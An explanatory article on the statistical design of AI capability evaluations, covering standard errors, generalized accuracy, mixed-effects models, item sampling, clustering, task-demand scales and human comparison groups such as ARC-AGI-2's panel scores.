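# Statistical design of evaluations of general AI capabilities

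## What it means to measure general ability with a test

An evaluation of an AI model is a test in which someone gives the model a set of tasks, scores its outputs and draws a conclusion from the scores. Most well-known evaluations use a *benchmark*, a fixed collection of tasks with a scoring rule, so that different groups can give different models the same test. For language models (the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, trained on very large amounts of text), the result is usually one number, the percentage of correct answers. Developers include that percentage in their announcements, and readers take it as a measure of how capable the model is.

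Consider an invented case. An evaluator gives a model 200 mathematics problems, one attempt each. The model solves 168 of them, and the evaluator reports a score of 84%. A reader could use that number to answer any of three questions:

- How well did this model do on these 200 problems?
- How well would it do on other problems of the same sort?
- How good is it at mathematical reasoning, or at reasoning in general?

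If a model solves 168 of the 200 problems on a test, its score on those problems might change by a few if it tried again. To say anything about other problems, the evaluator has to assume that the 200 resemble the ones left out. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, the expected score on the fixed problems, from generalized accuracy, the expected score over the wider population of problems that the benchmark stands for.

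An average score on school word problems describes performance on those kinds of problems, not general ability, however well the problems were sampled. Mathematical reasoning is a *construct*, the social scientists' term for an ability that an evaluator wants to measure but cannot observe directly. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) contrasts constructs with a person's height, which anyone can measure with a ruler. As *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes it, the benchmark GSM8K targets "multi-step mathematical reasoning" using grade-school word problems with short answers, scored by exact match. That target would seem to include proofs too, but GSM8K has none.

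A longer test would narrow the gap but not close it. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts a philosophical definition under which a system has a capability exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". Capability in this sense depends on what the model would do in circumstances that nobody has set up, so the evaluator has to infer it from performance on the test. A low score may come from a missing skill or from poor *elicitation*, which means adjusting prompts, tools and settings so that a model shows what it can do. Even without the skill, a model may score high if the test problems appeared in its training data.

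The inference also needs a theory of what ability is, and averaging scores, the usual practice, already assumes one. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, point out that a plain average treats every problem as equally informative. Item response theory, the method behind many adaptive school tests, gives more weight to problems that separate strong test-takers sharply from weak ones. Two models that both score 84% can therefore receive different ability estimates because they failed different problems. Jo and Wilson object that evaluators choose between these theories without noticing, though they do not claim that either is right.

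Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, distinguish a loose background concept ("good at maths"), a systematized concept (an explicit definition), the instrument (the problems and the scoring rule) and the individual measurements. They say machine-learning researchers tend to go straight from the background concept to the instrument. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, had already objected that a few influential benchmarks were being used as "general" measures of progress, although they were not valid for that purpose. Reporting only the percentage correct, with no claim about ability, would be honest, but people deciding whether to release, buy or ban a model need to know about more than its performance on 200 particular problems.

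### The basic terms

An *item* is one question or task in an evaluation, such as a single problem about the area of a field. The *target population* is the full set of tasks, people, runs or models about which the evaluator wants to draw a conclusion. For the invented test, it might be every word problem that could reasonably appear in a secondary-school textbook. The *estimand* is the exact quantity that the evaluation is meant to estimate. Here it might be the share of those textbook problems that the model solves on a first attempt, without a calculator. Writing out the estimand in full forces the evaluator to make decisions that a score of "84%" doesn't show, such as whether to count the first attempt or the best of five, and whether to allow a calculator.

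A *run* is one attempt by a model at one item. Two runs on the same item can differ because a language model usually picks its words partly at random, so it may get the field problem right on one run and wrong on the next. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a post for the machine-learning conference ICLR, identifies hardware and the evaluation procedure as other sources of variation, and notes that evaluators often treat models as deterministic anyway.

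The *harness* is the software around the model that sets prompts, tools, limits and scoring. In the example, it might be a script that asks for a final number, cuts the model off after 2,000 words and compares the number with an answer key. *Benchmark, Agent, and Tool-Use Harnesses for Large Language Models* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, argues that the harness now determines what a benchmark score means. That may be too strong, but a tighter word limit could lower the 84% score with no change to the model.

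A factor is anything that can vary in the test, such as the language of the problems. It is *fixed* if only the tested values matter and *random* if they represent a larger set. Suppose the evaluator gives the problems in English and French. Language is a fixed factor for a customer who works only in those two languages. It is a random factor for someone who wants to know how well the model performs across human languages, and two languages are a very small sample. The problems are also fixed for a reader interested only in the 200 problems tested and random for a reader interested in all problems of that kind, so the two readers need different calculations from the same data.

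### The standard error and the confidence interval

The simplest calculation treats items as random. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, asks the reader to imagine that the questions in a benchmark came by random draw from a much larger, unseen pool. A different draw would have given a somewhat different score. The *standard error* is the typical size of the error that comes from this luck of the draw, and for a proportion $p$ of correct answers on $n$ independent items it is

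$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For a score of 84% on 200 items, $p(1-p)$ is 0.84 × 0.16 = 0.1344. Dividing by 200 gives 0.000672, and the square root of that is a standard error of 0.026, or 2.6 percentage points. The error shrinks with the square root of $n$, so halving it to 1.3 points would take four times as many items, or 800.

A *confidence interval* is a range calculated from the score and its standard error. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the score, here from about 79% to 89%. If many evaluators each drew their own 200 problems from the pool and computed an interval this way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the model's true average over the pool. People often misread the 95% as the probability that this particular interval contains the true average.

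The formula assumes that items are independent. In DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark with many questions about each passage, a model that misunderstands one passage may get several questions wrong. For an Anthropic model, Miller computed a standard error on DROP of 0.44 points with the simple method and 1.34 with one that accounts for the grouping. NIST's *New Report* explains that the simple interval is too wide, however, when an evaluator cares only about the fixed items, because it includes uncertainty from sampling them.

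Papers rarely report even this simple calculation. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks between 2018 and 2024, and found uncertainty estimates or statistical tests in 16% of them.

### Random error and bias

In classical test theory, the early twentieth-century framework behind the plain average, an observed score is a true score plus a random error with a mean of zero. These errors cancel out as data accumulate, but a *bias* shifts every score in the same direction, so more data do not reduce it.

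Suppose, in another invented example, that the model would solve 84% of the problems in the pool, but the harness marks a right answer wrong whenever the model adds a unit ("12 metres" for "12"), which lowers the expected score to 80%. With 200 items, an evaluator who observed exactly 80% would compute an interval from 74.5% to 85.5%, which contains 84% only because it is so wide. With 20,000 items and the same observed score, the interval would shrink to between 79.4% and 80.6% and exclude 84%, so the evaluator would be more confident in a wrong estimate.

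Jo and Wilson argue that language models are especially prone to such shifts. They add terms to the classical equation for the phrasing of an item, for settings such as the degree of randomness in the output, and for context such as standing instructions to the model. A typical benchmark words each problem only one way, so any effect the wording has on the score recurs on every repetition. Whether this effect counts as bias depends on the estimand. It is part of the answer if the evaluator wants to know about these exact wordings, but an error if the claim covers the problem however a user might phrase it. Only testing other phrasings will reveal that error.

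In 2019 Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, a benchmark on which systems name the object in a photograph. Koyejo recounts in *Compass and certificate* that accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on the new set, while the ranking of the systems barely changed. The new images were somewhat harder, so the drop reflects both that difficulty and whatever had inflated the old scores. A confidence interval around an old score would not have shown that accuracy could fall this much. Similarly, MMLU is a set of 14,042 college-level multiple-choice questions, and a score of 84% on it has a standard error of 0.3 points by the simple formula. That standard error does not measure how well the questions capture general ability.

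### Why the matter is pressing in late 2026

Benchmark scores now inform decisions about deployment, policy and regulation, according to *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026). *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) adds safety assurances to these uses. Koyejo's essay explains why such uses require stronger evidence than model development does. A team that misreads a score while building a model loses some training time, but if a developer or regulator misreads one when deciding whether a model is ready for release, much of the harm falls on users who had no part in the measurement.

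Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when its scores no longer reliably separate the best models and those models are close to the highest level anyone has observed on it. They found saturation in 29 of 60 language benchmarks, more often in older ones. That count depends on how they calculated uncertainty. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating the results, they used the square root of the number of items in place of the number itself. For a score of 90% on 1,000 items, this raises the standard error from just under 1 point to more than 5, so more models look alike. When they switched to the full number of items, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of five saturation bands (most moved to a neighbouring band), although the ranking of benchmarks barely changed. The evidence that some benchmarks are much more saturated than others is therefore stronger than the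 evidence that nearly half are saturated. Epoch AI's *Are AI Benchmarks Doomed* describes two earlier waves of saturation but offers GPQA, a benchmark from the end of 2023, as one that can outlast such shifts.

Claims about general intelligence rest on these same tests. *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (Quanta Magazine, October 2026), an interview with the computer scientist Moritz Hardt, describes in its introduction new benchmarks for models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as "created and solved with clockwork regularity", with some purporting to measure "general intelligence". Hardt, who has written a book on benchmarks, calls them "the mistake that made machine learning" and considers them broken but fixable.

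*The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an article for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes how researchers put their test data on the internet and competed on it for years, although statistical theory required them to keep it locked away. This should have made the results worthless. Yet while the accuracy figures of image-recognition models did not carry over from one dataset to another, their rankings did so surprisingly well, even to a dataset that researchers had designed to be as unlike ImageNet as possible.

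That record is the strongest argument that benchmarks are useful, but it does little to show that they can measure general ability. A ranking shows which of two models is better, while "this model can do mathematics" is a claim about a model's level of ability. Hardt also doubts that rankings will remain as stable as they were. Nobody outside the developers knows what a language model was trained on, so a weaker model may score higher because its training prepared it better for the test. In benchmarks that combine many tasks into one ranking, adding a weak model can change the order of the top models. And as models become more capable than the people who grade them, researchers have fewer ways to check answers. He attributes the past success of benchmarks mostly to luck and wants a scientific basis for them before that luck runs out. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark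 Evaluations*, which invited comments on draft guidance until March 2026, acknowledges that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge".

### The choices an evaluator has to make

- Which construct to measure, and what decision or public claim the result should support.
- What the target population of tasks is, and how to draw items from it.
- Whether to compare the model with people, and if so with whom.
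- Which prompts, tools, settings and graders to use, and whether each is a fixed or a random factor.
- How many items to include and how many runs to make on each.
- What to write down before anyone sees a result.
- Who else should repeat the evaluation, and how much of the set-up they should share.
- How to word the conclusion so that its strength matches the evidence.

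## Drawing tasks that stand for a wider range of tasks

### Two accuracies, two intervals

Suppose that the evaluator of the invented mathematics test gives each of the 200 problems to the model ten times instead of once. The model solves some problems on every run and others on none, and on a few it succeeds six or seven times out of ten. Scores therefore vary for two reasons: the model has a better chance on some problems than on others, and runs on the same problem differ by luck. Miller writes the variance of a single score $s$ as the sum of these two parts,

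$$\mathrm{Var}(s) = \mathrm{Var}(x) + \mathbb{E}[\sigma_i^2],$$

where $x$ is the model's chance of success on an item and $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance between runs on item $i$.

For benchmark accuracy, as Keller and colleagues define it, anyone who repeats the measurement will use the same items, so $\mathrm{Var}(x)$ adds no error. For generalized accuracy the items are only a sample, so $\mathrm{Var}(x)$ counts in full. With $n$ items and $K$ runs on each, the standard errors are

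$$SE_{\text{benchmark}} = \sqrt{\frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma_i^2]}{nK}}, \qquad SE_{\text{generalized}} = \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(x) + \mathbb{E}[\sigma_i^2]/K}{n}}.$$

For a score of 84%, the total variance is 0.1344. If 0.05 of this comes from variation between runs and 0.0844 from differences between problems, ten runs on each of 200 problems give a standard error of 0.5 points for benchmark accuracy and 2.1 points for generalized accuracy. Extra runs would shrink the first error towards zero but hardly change the second, because the sample would still contain only 200 problems.

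A second invented model scores 80% on the same problems, with the same number of runs and the same variance between runs. The difference in benchmark accuracy is 4 points with a standard error of 0.7, so its 95% interval runs from 2.6 to 5.4 points, and the first model is clearly better on these 200 problems. But the two models tend to fail on different problems. If the difference in their chances of success has a standard deviation of 35 points across problems, the difference in generalized accuracy has a standard error of 2.6 points and a 95% interval from −1.0 to 9.0. The second model could score higher on a new set of 200 problems. NIST notes that on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

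Evaluators who run only part of a benchmark to save money face a smaller version of this problem. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) treats the benchmark as a finite population of $N$ items. The error from drawing $k$ of them at random is proportional to $\sqrt{(N-k)/[k(N-1)]}$. For a model that scores 84% on a benchmark of 1,000 items, a random sample of 200 estimates that score with a standard error of 2.3 points. Running all 1,000 items reduces the standard error to zero, but only for accuracy on that benchmark.

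### Modelling items and abilities together

NIST's report demonstrates the *generalized linear mixed model* (GLMM), which estimates generalized accuracy and the difficulty of each item at once. The method is new to most AI evaluators but standard in other fields. Mobility Engineering's *The Purpose of Mixed-Effects Models in Test and Evaluation* explains how defence testers use a simple mixed model to account for results varying from day to day, so that they can generalize beyond the few days they tested on. In an AI evaluation, items take the place of days.

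A simple GLMM for right-or-wrong scores has the form

$$\log\frac{p_{im}}{1-p_{im}} = \beta_m + u_i, \qquad u_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma_u^2),$$

where $p_{im}$ is the chance that model $m$ solves item $i$. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses essentially this equation to compare AI and human reviewers of scientific papers, with papers as the random factor. An evaluator would apply it as follows.

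1. Record every run as right or wrong, along with the model and the item, instead of averaging first.
2. Convert the chance of success to log-odds, the left side of the equation. A chance of 50% becomes 0 and a chance of 88% becomes 2. This keeps every prediction between 0% and 100%.
3. Give each language model its own number $\beta_m$, which represents its ability on items of this kind. The tested models are a fixed factor.
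4. Give each item its own number $u_i$, positive for easy items and negative for hard ones. Items are a random factor, so the equation assumes that these numbers come from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma_u$.
5. Fit all the numbers together, so that the results of every model help to estimate how much the items vary.
6. Convert back to a percentage by averaging over the whole distribution of items.

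The last step matters because a model's accuracy on an item of average difficulty can differ from its generalized accuracy. With $\beta_m = 2$ and $\sigma_u = 2$, the model has an 88% chance of success on an item of average difficulty, but its generalized accuracy is only 78%. Generalized accuracy is lower because easier items can raise the 88% chance by at most 12 points, while harder items can lower it by much more.

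Keller and colleagues tried the approach on simulated data and on 22 commercial models, which they tested on GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of varied reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (general-knowledge questions in many languages). On GPQA-Diamond, the three ways of estimating generalized accuracy gave similar scores, but the intervals were widest with the simple average, narrower with several runs per item, and narrowest with the GLMM.

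A narrower interval is an improvement only if it contains the true value as often as it should. Nobody knows the true generalized accuracy of a commercial model, so we can check this only in the simulations. NIST limits its claim to GLMMs that are "well specified". If a benchmark contained only very easy and nearly impossible items, a normal distribution would describe their difficulties badly. But the method offers ways to check such assumptions, which a plain average doesn't.

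It also separates variation between items from variation between runs. A group of models averaged roughly 83% on two parts of BIG-Bench Hard, word problems about small tables of data ("Penguins in a Table") and judgements on whether an argument is valid ("Formal Fallacies"). Repeated runs of the same question gave more consistent results on the table problems than on the fallacies, but results varied more from question to question. An evaluator who wants a better estimate of generalized accuracy on the table problems should therefore add questions, while extra runs would help more on the fallacies.

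### Where the items come from

Both the simple standard error and the GLMM assume that items are drawn at random from a population that Miller calls "hypothetical, infinite, unseen", but benchmark teams rarely draw items that way.

Bean and colleagues documented how teams choose the items in their benchmarks. From 46,114 articles at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, they kept the 2,189 whose titles or abstracts mentioned both benchmarks and language models. A small language model narrowed these to 522. Twenty-nine experts then chose the final 445 and answered 21 questions about each. In 12.3% of the articles, the team took items only from datasets that were easy to get (convenience sampling), and another 27.0% did so in part. Only 17.1% used any random sampling, including 7.0% that used no other method. Teams more often picked items deliberately to cover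 some range of tasks (55.2%) or filtered a larger set by rules (46.2%), and many combined methods.

These percentages are approximate. Two reviewers independently read a sample of 46 articles, and their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies publish without peer review. But errors in classifying the articles are very unlikely to explain why so few benchmarks meet an assumption that the usual formula requires for all of them.

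Choosing tasks for convenience can bias a result in ways that a confidence interval doesn't show. AIME, an American mathematics competition, bans calculators, so its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. Bean and colleagues point out that a benchmark made of AIME questions wouldn't predict how well a model handles larger numbers, which language models struggle with.

Researchers who measure scientific output had already argued about whether to treat their data as a sample from a larger "super-population". *Caveats for using statistical significance tests in research assessments* (2011) objects that this population is imaginary and circularly defined as whatever population the data would have come from if they had been a random sample. A textbook, *Foundations of Descriptive and Inferential Statistics* (2013), rules out any statistical inference from a convenience sample to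 its target population. By contrast, *Sampling Issues in Bibliometric Analysis* (2014) supports treating even a complete set of records as a sample, because people act on such data in the future and the current cases may belong to a larger population that includes future ones. That is a good reason to want generalized accuracy, but it doesn't show that the current items resemble the future ones.

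### Frames, strata, fresh items and narrower claims

An evaluator can make the assumption true by building a *sampling frame*, a list of everything in the target population, and drawing from it at random. For the invented test, the frame might be every word problem in the 40 textbooks that a country's schools use, and a computer could pick 200 of them. Writing the list requires agreement about what belongs on it, and no such list exists for "tasks that need reasoning". Bean and colleagues found that 78.2% of benchmark articles defined what they were measuring, but that nearly half of those definitions were contested.

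An evaluator with a frame can also divide the population into kinds of items, called strata, and draw from each separately. For example, 60% of the textbook problems might be arithmetic, 30% algebra and 10% geometry.

| Kind of problem | Share of the frame | Problems drawn | Solved | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 60% | 120 | 114 | 95% |
| Algebra | 30% | 60 | 45 | 75% |
| Geometry | 10% | 20 | 9 | 45% |

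If $W_h$ is the share of kind $h$ in the frame, $\hat p_h$ the model's score on it and $n_h$ the number of problems drawn, the estimate and its standard error are

$$\hat p = \sum_h W_h \hat p_h, \qquad SE = \sqrt{\sum_h W_h^2\,\frac{\hat p_h(1-\hat p_h)}{n_h}}.$$

The estimate is again 84%, but the standard error falls from 2.6 to 2.3 points because the number of geometry problems in the test no longer varies by chance. The geometry score is still very uncertain, with a standard error of 11 points. Drawing about 67 problems of each kind would cut that to 6 points and leave the overall standard error at 2.3. The evaluator would then need to weight the three scores by their shares of the frame, since a plain average would be 72%.

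The same weighting can partly correct a convenience sample. *Linking Administrative Data* (2017) describes how a researcher may assume that selection was random within each stratum and then correct the balance between strata. If the 200 problems had come from an exam archive with equal numbers of each kind, weighting would bring the misleading 72% back to 84%. But it would not correct the bias if all the archive's arithmetic problems used numbers that were easy to work with, so the researcher still has to persuade readers that selection within each kind was close to random.

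The evaluator can test that claim directly by drawing or writing new items to the same specification after the model's training has ended, then comparing the scores. If scores drop by more than sampling error would explain, either the model had seen the old items or the old items were unrepresentative. On GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark, models have scored significantly lower on a new set of similar questions. Bean and colleagues attribute this to contamination, the presence of test items in training data, and recommend that every benchmark keep some items back. In July 2026 NIST announced a programme that tests models on datasets developers can't see, as PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports. Keeping items secret guards against contamination, but it doesn't make a convenience sample representative.

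An evaluator with no sampling frame and no fresh items can make a narrower claim. *When Pair Count Is Not the Sample Size* (2026), which analyses comparisons between AI agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps), does this in its limitations section. It describes exactly the agents on the leaderboards and makes no claim about future entries, because it has neither a sampling frame nor a defensible reason to treat the entries as interchangeable. The equivalent for items is to report accuracy on the benchmark, with an interval for that accuracy, and to argue in words for any wider relevance. This should be the default for most existing benchmarks, although it doesn't give buyers or regulators the number they most want, an estimate of performance on the wider range of tasks.

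### Items that come in groups

Even a random draw can give misleading precision if the items arrive in groups, or clusters, as in DROP, where many questions share a passage. Miller's adjustment takes the distance of each item's score from the overall average and adds up these deviations within each cluster. If $D_c$ is the total for cluster $c$, the standard error is, apart from a correction that is negligible in a long test,

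$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c D_c^2}.$$

The standard error grows when a model tends to succeed or fail on a whole cluster together, because the deviations add up. If results within a cluster are unrelated, the deviations largely cancel out and the standard error is close to what the simple formula gives.

Miller applied both formulas to results from Anthropic models on three benchmarks. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of independent items, so dividing the number of items by the square of the ratio gives the number of independent items that would provide as much information.

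| Benchmark | Items | Clusters | Simple standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio | Equivalent independent items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | about 2,890 |
| MGSM (mathematics in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | about 707 |

RACE-H has barely a third as many items as DROP but gives almost three times as much information about the wider population. MGSM contains 250 school problems, each in ten languages. A model that gets a problem wrong in English will often get it wrong in French too. The benchmark would be equivalent to 250 independent items if all ten versions of a problem always had the same result, and to 2,500 if their results were independent.

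Benchmarks are clusters of tasks. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) fitted a generalized linear mixed model to 29,923 results from 54 models and 13 harnesses on 1,117 tasks from nine benchmarks. The equation includes one term for how well a model suits a particular benchmark and another for how well a model and a harness suit each other on that benchmark. Either can change how models rank even when their average ability stays the same. For a claim about agent tasks in general, the sample is nine benchmarks, and adding tasks to those benchmarks doesn't make that sample larger.

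### Planning for diversity

Evaluators can lay out a grid of the combinations a test should cover before they write any items. For example, a hypothetical test with four domains (say law, biology, accounting and programming), three levels of difficulty, five languages and two answer formats has 120 combinations. With 240 items, the evaluator can put two in each, which gives 60 items per domain, 80 per level, 48 per language and 120 per format. With only 120 items, one per combination still balances all four factors. The results for a single combination provide almost no information on their own, but the totals for each domain or language aren't skewed by a chance excess of, for instance, hard law questions in Portuguese.

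Question writers' difficulty labels are a poor guide to what is hard for models. NIST estimated the difficulty of each GPQA-Diamond question from the results of its 22 models and found only a weak relationship with the writers' labels. Questions labeled hard for undergraduates and those labeled expert level had about the same median difficulty for the models, but chemistry questions were clearly harder than physics or biology questions. NIST leaves open whether different questions are difficult for people and models or the labels are wrong even for people. In either case, an evaluator who wants a spread of difficulty should try the items on a few models first.

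An evaluator testing several languages has to choose between translating the same items and writing new ones in each language. Translated items compare languages more precisely, because only the wording changes. New items cover more of the target population, as the MGSM figures show. Translation can also carry one country's assumptions, such as its school curriculum or currency, into every language.

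A task's format can make it harder or easier for reasons unrelated to the construct. Random guessing scores about 25% on multiple-choice questions with four options. Bean and colleagues found that 21.1% of benchmarks required structured output such as JSON, a data format in which a misplaced bracket can invalidate an otherwise correct answer. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Bean and colleagues recommend testing the format skill separately, and including several phrasings of an item because models are sensitive to small changes in wording. Those phrasings form a cluster, so an evaluator shouldn't count them as independent items.

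### Describing tasks by what they demand

"Domain" and "difficulty" are loose categories, and two evaluators may fill the same grid with very different items. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) describes items more exactly, using a system called ADeLe (for "annotated demand levels") that rates each item on 18 scales running from 0 to 5 and above. Eleven scales cover general capabilities such as attention and logical reasoning, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover other sources of difficulty, which are how unusual the item is and how long. On the quantitative reasoning scale, for example, basic arithmetic rates low and an Olympiad proof rates high, according to *ADeLe*, a summary by Microsoft, one of the institutions involved.

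The team wrote a scoring guide for each scale, and the language model GPT-4o applied the guides to 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks. Five people also rated a sample and then reached a consensus. GPT-4o's agreement with that consensus averaged 0.86, where 1 is perfect. The team then ran 15 models on the items. To measure a model's ability on one scale, they took the items at each level of that scale whose demands on the other scales were no higher, and calculated the share the model solved. They then fitted a falling curve to those shares. The ability score is the level at which the model has a 50% chance of success.

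This explains results that look contradictory. One of the 15, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, scored 90.5% on GSM8K and 13.3% on OlymMATH Hard, though both benchmarks are presented as tests of mathematical reasoning. The model's ability is 4.5 in quantitative reasoning and 4.3 in logical reasoning. A typical GSM8K item requires 2 in quantitative reasoning and 1 in logical reasoning, while OlymMATH Hard items require about 4 and sometimes 5.

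The ratings also show how far benchmarks depart from their stated purpose. Zhou and colleagues call a benchmark sensitive to an ability if its items have an average demand of at least 2 on that ability's scale and a standard deviation of at least 1. They call it specific if its average demand on every unrelated scale is below 2. None of the 20 benchmarks met both conditions for everything it was meant to measure. MedCalcBench, which is meant to test medical calculation, mostly tested whether a model could find the relevant details in a long text. The team chose these cut-offs, and different ones could change the exact results.

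Predicting success on tasks that nobody used to build the predictor is a stronger test of the scales. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple predictor on the demand ratings and measured how well it separated successes from failures, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.84 on new items from familiar tasks, 0.81 on unfamiliar tasks and 0.75 on unfamiliar benchmarks. A much larger predictor, a language model trained on the text of the questions, matched it on familiar tasks but scored 0.79 on unfamiliar ones. Standard errors can't provide this kind of evidence, because calculating them assumes that untested items are similar to tested ones. The drop to 0.75 shows that some of that similarity is lost when the benchmark changes.

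ADeLe covers only text and has very few good items at level 5 or above. The models in the study date from early 2025 or before, so profiling the strongest models of late 2026 would require harder items and probably longer scales.

### Ability domains, profiles and single numbers

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) starts from human abilities instead of tasks. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To measure this, it uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from more than a century of statistical work on human ability tests. Ten broad abilities each contribute up to 10 percentage points to a total score of 100%.

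| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

This framework covers vision, hearing and the storage of new memories, which ADeLe leaves out. It is much less helpful for sampling, because Hendrycks and colleagues specify kinds of task and give examples, all in English, but supply no dataset. Anyone may grade a system by hand with the best tests available, so two graders could reach different totals without either making a mistake. The domains also come from how people differ from one another, and that structure may not fit machines. ADeLe's scales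 describe the test items themselves, so an evaluator can look for gaps in a test before running any model on it.

The ADeLe Team argues, in an essay urging others to adopt its method, that frameworks like that of Hendrycks and colleagues can't predict performance well because they have no common scale for tasks and abilities. But the team also concedes that the initial choice of abilities matters less than checking them against real results, which suggests that the ten human domains could be tested the same way.

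Hendrycks and colleagues warn that their total score can mislead, so they recommend reporting the whole profile of scores. A system could score 90% with no long-term memory, and it would have to relearn its job every day. The total also depends on how much weight each ability gets. If knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics counted double, GPT-5 would score 66% instead of 57%.

Single indices have a similar problem with weights. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the work behind Epoch AI's capabilities index, places models and benchmarks on one scale using each model's average score on each benchmark. The paper acknowledges that splitting a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty would in effect double its weight, even though the questions and answers stayed the same. It uses averages because many benchmarks publish no item-level results, and averages let the index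 cover a wider range of tasks.

Summarizing a model's scores in a single index loses little information if models that are better at one thing are usually better at everything. Some statistical analyses of benchmark scores find a single dominant factor and others find two or three, and the number depends on which models they include. An index may be enough for tracking progress over the years. But someone choosing a model to check invoices in Polish needs to know how well it handles Polish and arithmetic, and two models with the same index value may differ on both.

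## Choosing the people a model is compared with

The result of a comparison between a model and people depends on which people are sampled, as well as which tasks. The invented model that solves 84% of 200 school mathematics problems does better than adults who average 55% on them, but worse than mathematics students who average 93%. An evaluator who writes that the model performs "at human level" therefore has to specify the group it was compared with.

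People also decide questions that an answer key cannot, such as whether a summary is fair, and take part in studies of how much better they work with a model than without it. Each role has its own target population. A comparison group should represent the people named in the claim. Judges should represent the people whose opinion determines whether an answer is good, such as practising doctors for a treatment plan. Participants in studies of model use should resemble the model's future users in their knowledge of the subject and their experience with AI.

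Evaluators often recruit whoever is easy to find, such as students, online crowd workers or colleagues. Crowd workers who rush through a test lower the human score, which makes the model look better by comparison. Judges from one country favor answers that suit that country. *Life After Benchmark Saturation (2026)* measured how much AI agents help researchers rerun the computations behind published papers, and found a statistically significant benefit. But it had only five participants, all coauthors of the study. They knew when they were using AI and may have worked harder when they were. They published logs of their sessions, so outsiders can check what happened, but can't tell from the logs how researchers with no stake in the result would have performed.

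### Two human levels from the same data

ARC-AGI-2 is a benchmark of visual puzzles. The test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. ARC Prize (2025), the foundation behind the benchmark, published two human scores at its launch, 60% for the average test-taker and 100% for a panel. The panel score means that each puzzle was solved by at least two people.

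Both scores come from the same testing programme. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *ARC-AGI-2*, describe 407 people who worked alone at computers in 90-minute sessions and made 13,405 attempts at 1,848 test grids. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), a web summary of that work, gives an average of nine or ten people per puzzle. The team then removed every puzzle that fewer than two people had solved. The 100% therefore results from how the puzzles were chosen, and it would have been the same however badly people had done on the discarded ones.

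A panel can score far above its members even without such a rule. Suppose that nine people try each puzzle and that each has a 60% chance on every one. The share of puzzles that at least two of them solve is

$$1 - 0.4^9 - 9 \times 0.6 \times 0.4^8 = 0.996,$$

or 99.6%, although no member of the panel can expect to solve more than 60%. The rule also lets in some very hard puzzles. If each person has only a 20% chance on a puzzle, at least two of nine will still solve it 56% of the time.

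At launch, the choice between the average test-taker and the panel hardly mattered, because the best AI system in ARC Prize's table scored about 4%, far below both. A model that scores 80% is well above the average test-taker and well below the panel, so a headline writer could truthfully call it "superhuman" or "below human level".

Even the average human score depends on how it is calculated. Chollet and colleagues report success on 62% of all attempts, including those at puzzles they later discarded. For the final puzzles, they report 66% across all attempts and 75% when they aggregate results by task. The selection rule may explain part of the gap between 66% and 75%. Some puzzles had only two test-takers and were kept only if both succeeded. These perfect scores get more weight when every puzzle counts equally than when every attempt does.

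The simple formula gives the 62% a standard error of 0.4 points, but it treats 13,405 attempts as independent when they came from only 407 people. People are clusters here, just as reading passages are in DROP. The standard error also doesn't account for how the team recruited its test-takers. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2*, the benchmark's page, describes them as members of the general public in San Diego, and only 70% of those who registered showed up. Chollet and colleagues found no clear relationship between scores and occupation, technical experience or any other trait that people reported, which they take as evidence that the puzzles test general problem-solving. This is also some reassurance about the sample, but people who volunteer for 90 minutes of puzzles may differ from those who don't in ways the study did not record.

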